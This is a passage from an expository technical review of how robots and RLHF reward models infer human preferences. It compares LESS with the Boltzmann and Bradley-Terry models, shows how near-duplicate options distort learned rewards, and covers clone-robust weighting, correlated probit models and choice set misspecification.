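For every demonstration, the researchers drew ten random sets of alternatives at each of five sizes (10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 trajectories) and ran both models on each set. They measured inconsistency by summing the KL divergence over all pairs of the ten resulting posteriors, so a robot that reached the same posterior every time would score zero.

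In the laptop task, LESS was significantly more consistent with 10, 30 and 100 alternatives (p < 0.001 for each), but there was no significant difference with 300 or 1,000. Results from the table task also favoured LESS. In the human task, the two models differed significantly only with 1,000 alternatives, where the other tasks would suggest the smallest difference. Bobu suggests that the demonstrations in this task were more ambiguous, but the study did not test this explanation.

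The LESS model's greater consistency did not always change the robot's conclusion. In an example from the table task with two sets of 100 alternatives, the same reward function was most probable under both models each time, but the robot's confidence varied more under the Boltzmann model. A robot that acts only on its best guess would have behaved the same way under either model. Confidence would matter if the robot used it to decide whether to ask for another demonstration.

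Sampling also makes LESS's advantage harder to explain. A sample can be crowded in one region because many possible trajectories lie there or because the sampling method favours that region. Importance weighting, a standard statistical correction, divides each sampled trajectory's weight by the probability of drawing it. This removes the effect of the sampling method and recovers the ordinary Boltzmann sum. LESS reduces the effect of both kinds of crowding, so greater consistency alone is not evidence that people group similar trajectories. Comparing LESS with an importance-weighted Boltzmann model would help to separate the two effects.

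### Pooling the demonstrations

The researchers repeated the analysis with all 12 people's demonstrations of a task combined, as a designer might do to learn what the average user wants. This time the Boltzmann model had the advantage. In the laptop task, it was more consistent than LESS when the sets of alternatives were smallest, and both models became highly consistent as the sets grew.

Bobu attributes the reversal to over-learning. A single demonstration may fall in a crowded region of one sample and a sparse region of another, and the Boltzmann model infers much more from it in the sparse region. With 12 demonstrations, it is much more likely that at least one falls in a sparse region. The demonstrations in sparse regions dominate the Boltzmann result, which stays stable as long as they all support the same reward function.

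This explanation fits the left-right example, where one left demonstration outweighed two right ones. It is still untested, but one test would be to remove the demonstrations in sparse regions and see whether the Boltzmann model becomes less consistent.

If the account is right, the Boltzmann model was consistent because it gave little weight to most of the demonstrations, which doesn't count in its favour. The same reasoning weakens the single-demonstration result in favour of LESS, because a learner that ignored the data and always returned its prior, or one that always chose the same wrong answer, would also be perfectly consistent. Since the true rewards were unknown, the study could not show which model was more accurate. Bobu leaves open whether the Boltzmann model might be preferable when there are enough varied demonstrations.

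### A comparison on real driving

A robot can also test an inferred reward by using it to predict behavior it has not yet seen. In *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020) did this with recorded roundabout traffic. Citing the LESS paper, they divided feature space into equal bins and resampled the alternatives so that each bin held about the same number, then applied the ordinary Boltzmann formula. This evens out feature density more coarsely than LESS does.

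Wu and colleagues learned from 80 trajectories of cars driving freely and tested on 33. Resampling the alternative trajectories to even them out reduced the average distance between the predicted and actual trajectories from 0.26 to 0.21 metres. For cars merging into traffic, the distance rose slightly, from 0.067 to 0.072 metres. The actual trajectories became more probable in both settings, but this measure is harder to interpret than distance because a trajectory's probability depends on the alternatives in the denominator. Unless both versions used the same alternatives for scoring, resampling could raise the probability even if the learned reward were no better.

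## What similar options mean for learning human values

When a system infers someone's values from their choices, the number of alternatives the system lists can make it misjudge how strongly they hold a value. This problem extends beyond movement. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of human feedback as Boltzmann choices from a set of options, even when the person does not think of themselves as choosing. Someone who switches a robot off, for instance, implicitly chooses a trajectory in which the robot stops over the one it was about to follow. For each kind of feedback, the designer specifies the options and a grounding function, which translates each option into robot trajectories so that the robot can work out the option's reward.

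| Feedback | Options the robot assumes the person had |
|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories shown |
| Off switch | Switching the robot off or leaving it on |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory |
| Physical correction | Every possible push on the arm |
| Language | Every instruction that fits the task |

The last three lists can contain many near-duplicates. Suppose a person can tell a robot either to avoid a rug or to cross it, and 75% of their instructions are to avoid it. If the robot lists one wording of each instruction and β is 1, it infers that avoiding the rug is better by about 1.1 units of reward. If it lists three wordings of "avoid the rug" and still only one of "cross the rug", it infers that the person doesn't care. With ten wordings of "avoid the rug", it infers that the person would rather have it cross. These wordings are exact duplicates because the grounding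 function gives them the same trajectories. A designer could apply LESS to language by counting instructions as similar when they lead to similar trajectories.

Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann formula as the most random way to choose when average reward is a fixed amount below the best possible. Their measure of randomness, entropy, counts each listed option separately, so this justification depends on how the designer lists the options. They also acknowledge the risk that the designer may get the choice set wrong when it is unobserved.

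### Why pairwise comparisons mostly escape the problem

Developers of language models commonly collect comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators typically see a prompt with two answers and pick the one they prefer. The developers fit a reward model, usually a neural network that scores answers, to these choices. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The usual formula for the annotators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann model for two options:

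P(a over b) = exp(R(a)) / [exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b))]

LESS gives the same probabilities. It divides the weight of answer a by the sum of a's similarity to itself and its similarity to b, and divides the weight of b in the same way. With a Gaussian kernel, every answer has the same similarity to itself, and a is as similar to b as b is to a, so the two divisors are equal and cancel, however alike the answers are.

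The cancellation happens only if the designer counts just the two answers on the annotator's screen when measuring similarity. If the designer counted every answer the language model could have written, LESS would penalize an answer for having near-copies that the annotator never saw.

### Queries with more than two answers

With three or more answers, the divisors can differ. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows how near-duplicates can then make the learned reward contradict the majority's preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer one kind of answer, 40% prefer another, and nobody cares which answer of their preferred kind they get. If a query contains two answers of the popular kind and one of the other, the choices split 30%, 30% and 40%. A reward model that assumes IIA scores the less popular kind higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. If LESS treats the two popular answers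 as identical, it scores the popular kind higher by ln(3/2), or about 0.41, the same as a pairwise query would give.

Xu and colleagues prove a more general result for two kinds of people and two kinds of answer. With enough data, the reward model gives a higher reward to the less popular kind whenever the popular kind's average share of the answers exceeds its share of the votes, counting only queries that contain both kinds. For example, if a language model writes the popular kind 80% of the time and each query has four answers, the popular kind makes up about 66% of the answers in mixed queries. It then needs more than about 66% of the votes in those queries to get the higher reward. This threshold rises as the language model writes the popular kind more often. The result also holds for direct preference optimization, which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate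 reward model.

They also tested this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models answered the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and GPT-3.5's answers tended to be shorter while GPT-4's were more informative. GPT-4 also acted as the annotators, instructed to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. It chose GPT-4's answers about 70% of the time, whether a query had two answers or four.

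The researchers trained one reward model on 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and one GPT-4 answer each, and another on 800 queries with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers each. On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices and almost always scored GPT-4's answer higher. The one trained on sets of four predicted fewer than half and tended to score GPT-3.5's answer higher.

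The experiment used simulated annotators, and its reported results cover only one question, but the direction of the error follows from the vote shares. The GPT-3.5 answer received about 30% of the votes in each set of four answers, while the three GPT-4 answers split the other 70%, or about 23% each. Under IIA, the GPT-3.5 answer must therefore have a reward about 0.25 higher than each GPT-4 answer.

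Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each choice among several answers into pairwise choices might be more robust. The simplest conversion, which counts the chosen answer as beating each of the other three, does not help in this example. Over 100 queries, GPT-3.5 gets 90 wins over GPT-4 answers and only 70 losses, which again puts it ahead by 0.25. This happens because, when a GPT-4 answer is chosen, two of its three wins are over other GPT-4 answers. A full ranking of the four answers would avoid this, because an annotator who wants an informative answer would place all three GPT-4 answers above the GPT-3.5 answer. Splitting these rankings into pairs would give GPT-3.5 90 wins and 210 losses, the correct ratio of 30 to 70.

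Some training methods can misrepresent people's preferences even when they learn from pairwise data. Inclusive learning aims to make a language model reflect the range of preferences in a population, and uses the log-probability of each answer as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea to another, and the model can express the popular idea in 10 equally likely ways and the other in 100. To fit the comparisons, each wording of the popular idea must be 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the other. But the other idea has ten times as many wordings, so the model expresses the popular idea only about 13% of the time. Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since an idea that takes more words to express usually has more possible wordings.

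### Near-duplicates when annotators disagree

Even when the Bradley-Terry model describes each annotator perfectly, the reward learned with it can depend on near-duplicates in the dataset. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that this happens when a single reward function has to represent people with different preferences.

In their case study, the language model GPT-4o mini wrote short descriptions of Paris and also played three types of annotator. Each type really liked one topic, was mildly interested in a second and was very uninterested in a third:

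| Share of annotators | Really like | Mildly interested in | Very uninterested in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Romance | Art | Food |
| 30% | Food | Romance | Art |
| 30% | Art | Food | Romance |

The researchers built two datasets of 1,000 comparisons. The descriptions in the first focused on food, art or romance. The second added restaurants, a near-duplicate of food. The standard method gave the highest average reward to romance on the first dataset and to art on the second.

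To see why adding restaurants helps art, suppose that every annotator always picks the topic they prefer. Romance then beats art 70% of the time, art beats food 70% of the time, and food beats romance 60% of the time. When every pair of options appears equally often, the standard method ranks options by their average win rate, which works out as follows:

| Topic | Win rate against the other topics | Win rate after adding restaurants |
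|---|---|---|
| Romance | 55% | 50% |
| Art | 50% | 57% |
| Food | 45% | 47% |

Art does well in comparisons with food and romance does badly, so adding a second food topic helps art and drops romance to second place, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

This problem comes from combining comparisons from different people. If all the comparisons came from one person who followed the Bradley-Terry model, the standard method's estimates would approach that person's true rewards as the data grew, even if the dataset contained many near-duplicates. LESS instead corrects the prediction of a single choice when the options include near-duplicates. It would not change the Paris result, because every query has two answers.

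Procaccia and colleagues instead change how much each comparison counts toward the learned rewards. They represent each answer as a point in a space of features, and set its weight to the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the dataset. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. Two nearly identical answers split roughly the weight that one would have had alone, and the other answers' weights barely change. They prove that if the data is representative and annotators give similar answers similar rewards, adding a copy of an answer changes the learned rewards by an arbitrarily small amount when the copy is close enough.

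In the Paris study, this weighted method gave nearly the same rewards on both datasets. Like LESS, it depends on the designer's choice of features. The designer must also choose the boundaries of the space, and the researchers found that romance still ranked highest under two different choices. They designed the study to demonstrate the problem and do not claim to know how often near-duplicates distort real datasets.

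Removing the effect of duplicates still doesn't reveal how strongly people hold their preferences. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover a population's average rewards from pairwise choices, even with unlimited data. For example, option b beats option a two-thirds of the time if everyone values b more by 0.69 units of reward. Option b also wins two-thirds of the time if half the people value it more by 6.9 units and the other half value it less by 0.69. The average advantage of b is 0.69 in the first population and about 3.1 in the second, but the comparisons look the same.

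### What comparisons of three reveal

Pairwise comparisons also provide little information about which options people regard as similar. LESS and the Boltzmann model make the same predictions for every pair, so no number of pairwise choices could show which model is right or what bandwidth LESS should use.

*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for the correlated probit model, in which the values that a randomly chosen person places on the options follow a joint normal distribution. Each option has an average value, and each pair of options has a correlation, which is high if people who like one more than average tend to like the other more than average too. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce the same pairwise choices.

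When all the options have the same average value, choices between any two split evenly, whatever the correlations. Suppose one path goes left and two go right, and people's values for all three have the same average and variance. If the values are independent, people choose each path a third of the time when all three are available. If the values of the two right-hand paths have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and none with the value of the left path, people choose the left path about 45% of the time, and this rises towards half as the correlation approaches 1. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that choices among three options are enough to recover all the averages and correlations, apart from differences that would not affect any choice.

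Unlike LESS, the correlated probit also lets similarity affect a choice between two options. Suppose one option is better on average by 0.5 and each option's value has a standard deviation of 1. People choose the better one 64% of the time if the values are independent, but 87% of the time if their correlation is 0.9. This fits a choice between two nearly identical essays, one of which has an extra typing error. Even if the error matters little, people will usually choose the essay without it because the two differ in almost nothing else.

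The researchers tested the models on people's ratings or rankings of sushi, jokes and films. They took six items that one person had rated or ranked, gave each model the person's ranking of four, and used the model to predict which of the other two the person preferred. The table gives median accuracy for four of the datasets. Logit is the model that assumes IIA. The MovieLens results are for films with at least 50,000 ratings, and the Netflix results are for films with at least 150,000.

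| Dataset | Logit | Probit trained on pairs | Probit trained on best-of-three choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi (every person ranked every item) | 66% | 65% | 68% |
| Jokes | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| MovieLens | 59% | 55% | 59% |
| Netflix | 61% | 56% | 61% |

Training on best-of-three choices clearly improved the probit model, but the probit still rarely did better than the simpler logit model. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in the items' average popularity, which the logit can already capture. In artificial data with equal average popularity and strong correlations, the logit scored 50%, no better than chance, while the probit trained on best-of-three choices reached 79%.

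Correlations mattered more when the researchers used the models to choose a menu of two kinds of sushi. The logit picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which are both popular but appeal to many of the same people. The probit trained on best-of-three choices paired ordinary tuna with sea urchin, which divides opinion. More people in the test group found their favourite on the probit's menu.

These results and those of Xu and colleagues have different implications for RLHF. Queries with more than two answers can cause errors in a reward model that assumes IIA, but they also provide the information needed to replace that assumption. A developer who uses such queries therefore needs a model that accounts for similarity.

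### Errors that LESS does not address

LESS accounts for similar options on the robot's list, but the list may include options that the person never considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches their eye. The shopper doesn't notice that the shop also sells a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two infers that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. With only two packets on its list, the robot would infer the same thing under LESS as under the Boltzmann model.

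Freedman and colleagues tested several ways a robot can be wrong about a person's choice set, using simulated grid worlds that contained lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path they had considered, while the robot assumed they had chosen from a different set of paths. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's actual choice set.

Regret was highest, averaging 2.06, when the person had not considered the best path and the person's and robot's sets each contained paths that the other lacked. It averaged 0.23 when the person had not considered the best path but the robot's set included everything the person had considered. The median was zero in both cases, and a few extreme failures raised the 2.06 average. In the worst failures, the person's path was the worst one in the robot's set, so the robot inferred the opposite of their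 preferences. In one example, it concluded that someone who wanted to avoid lava and finish quickly liked long paths through lava.

Based on these results, Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers err towards assuming a larger choice set. A larger set of trajectories will usually contain more near-duplicates, which LESS could keep from distorting the inference. But if the person had overlooked a distinct path, LESS would still treat it as one they had rejected.

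People also repeat mistakes. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes someone who can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. A robot that knows the person wants a short walk and uses the Boltzmann model will still predict route B on the fifth day, because the model treats each day's choice as independent of the others. LESS, applied to each day separately, has the same limitation.

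Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative is a probability distribution over policies. A policy is a rule for how to act in every situation, and the distribution makes each one more probable the higher its expected total reward:

p(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total reward. After watching the person for four days, the robot assigns higher probability to policies that take route A, so it predicts that the person will take route A on the fifth day.

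In recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook together, the Boltzmann model predicted players' next actions no better than chance in any of the three kitchens tested. The policy distribution did almost as well as a model trained to imitate human players, although its only human data were the player's earlier actions in the same game, which lasted less than three minutes.

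The robot knew the reward in these tests. Laidlaw and Dragan left reward inference, where the difference could be large, to future work. A robot that does not know what a walker wants would treat four days on route A as four separate pieces of evidence that the walker likes that route. If the walker is following a habit, the last three days add much less evidence than the first.

*Human irrationality* simulated robots learning from people with consistent biases. A robot that treated such a person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behavior and kept its prior. Knowing the type of bias, even without its exact strength, was enough to do better than assuming noisy rationality.

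A bias can even make behavior more informative if the robot models it correctly. In one driving example, a driver who plans far ahead merges and stays in the same lane whether they prefer high or low speeds, so the robot can't learn which they prefer. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake if they like speed, but stays in the lane if they prefer to go slowly.
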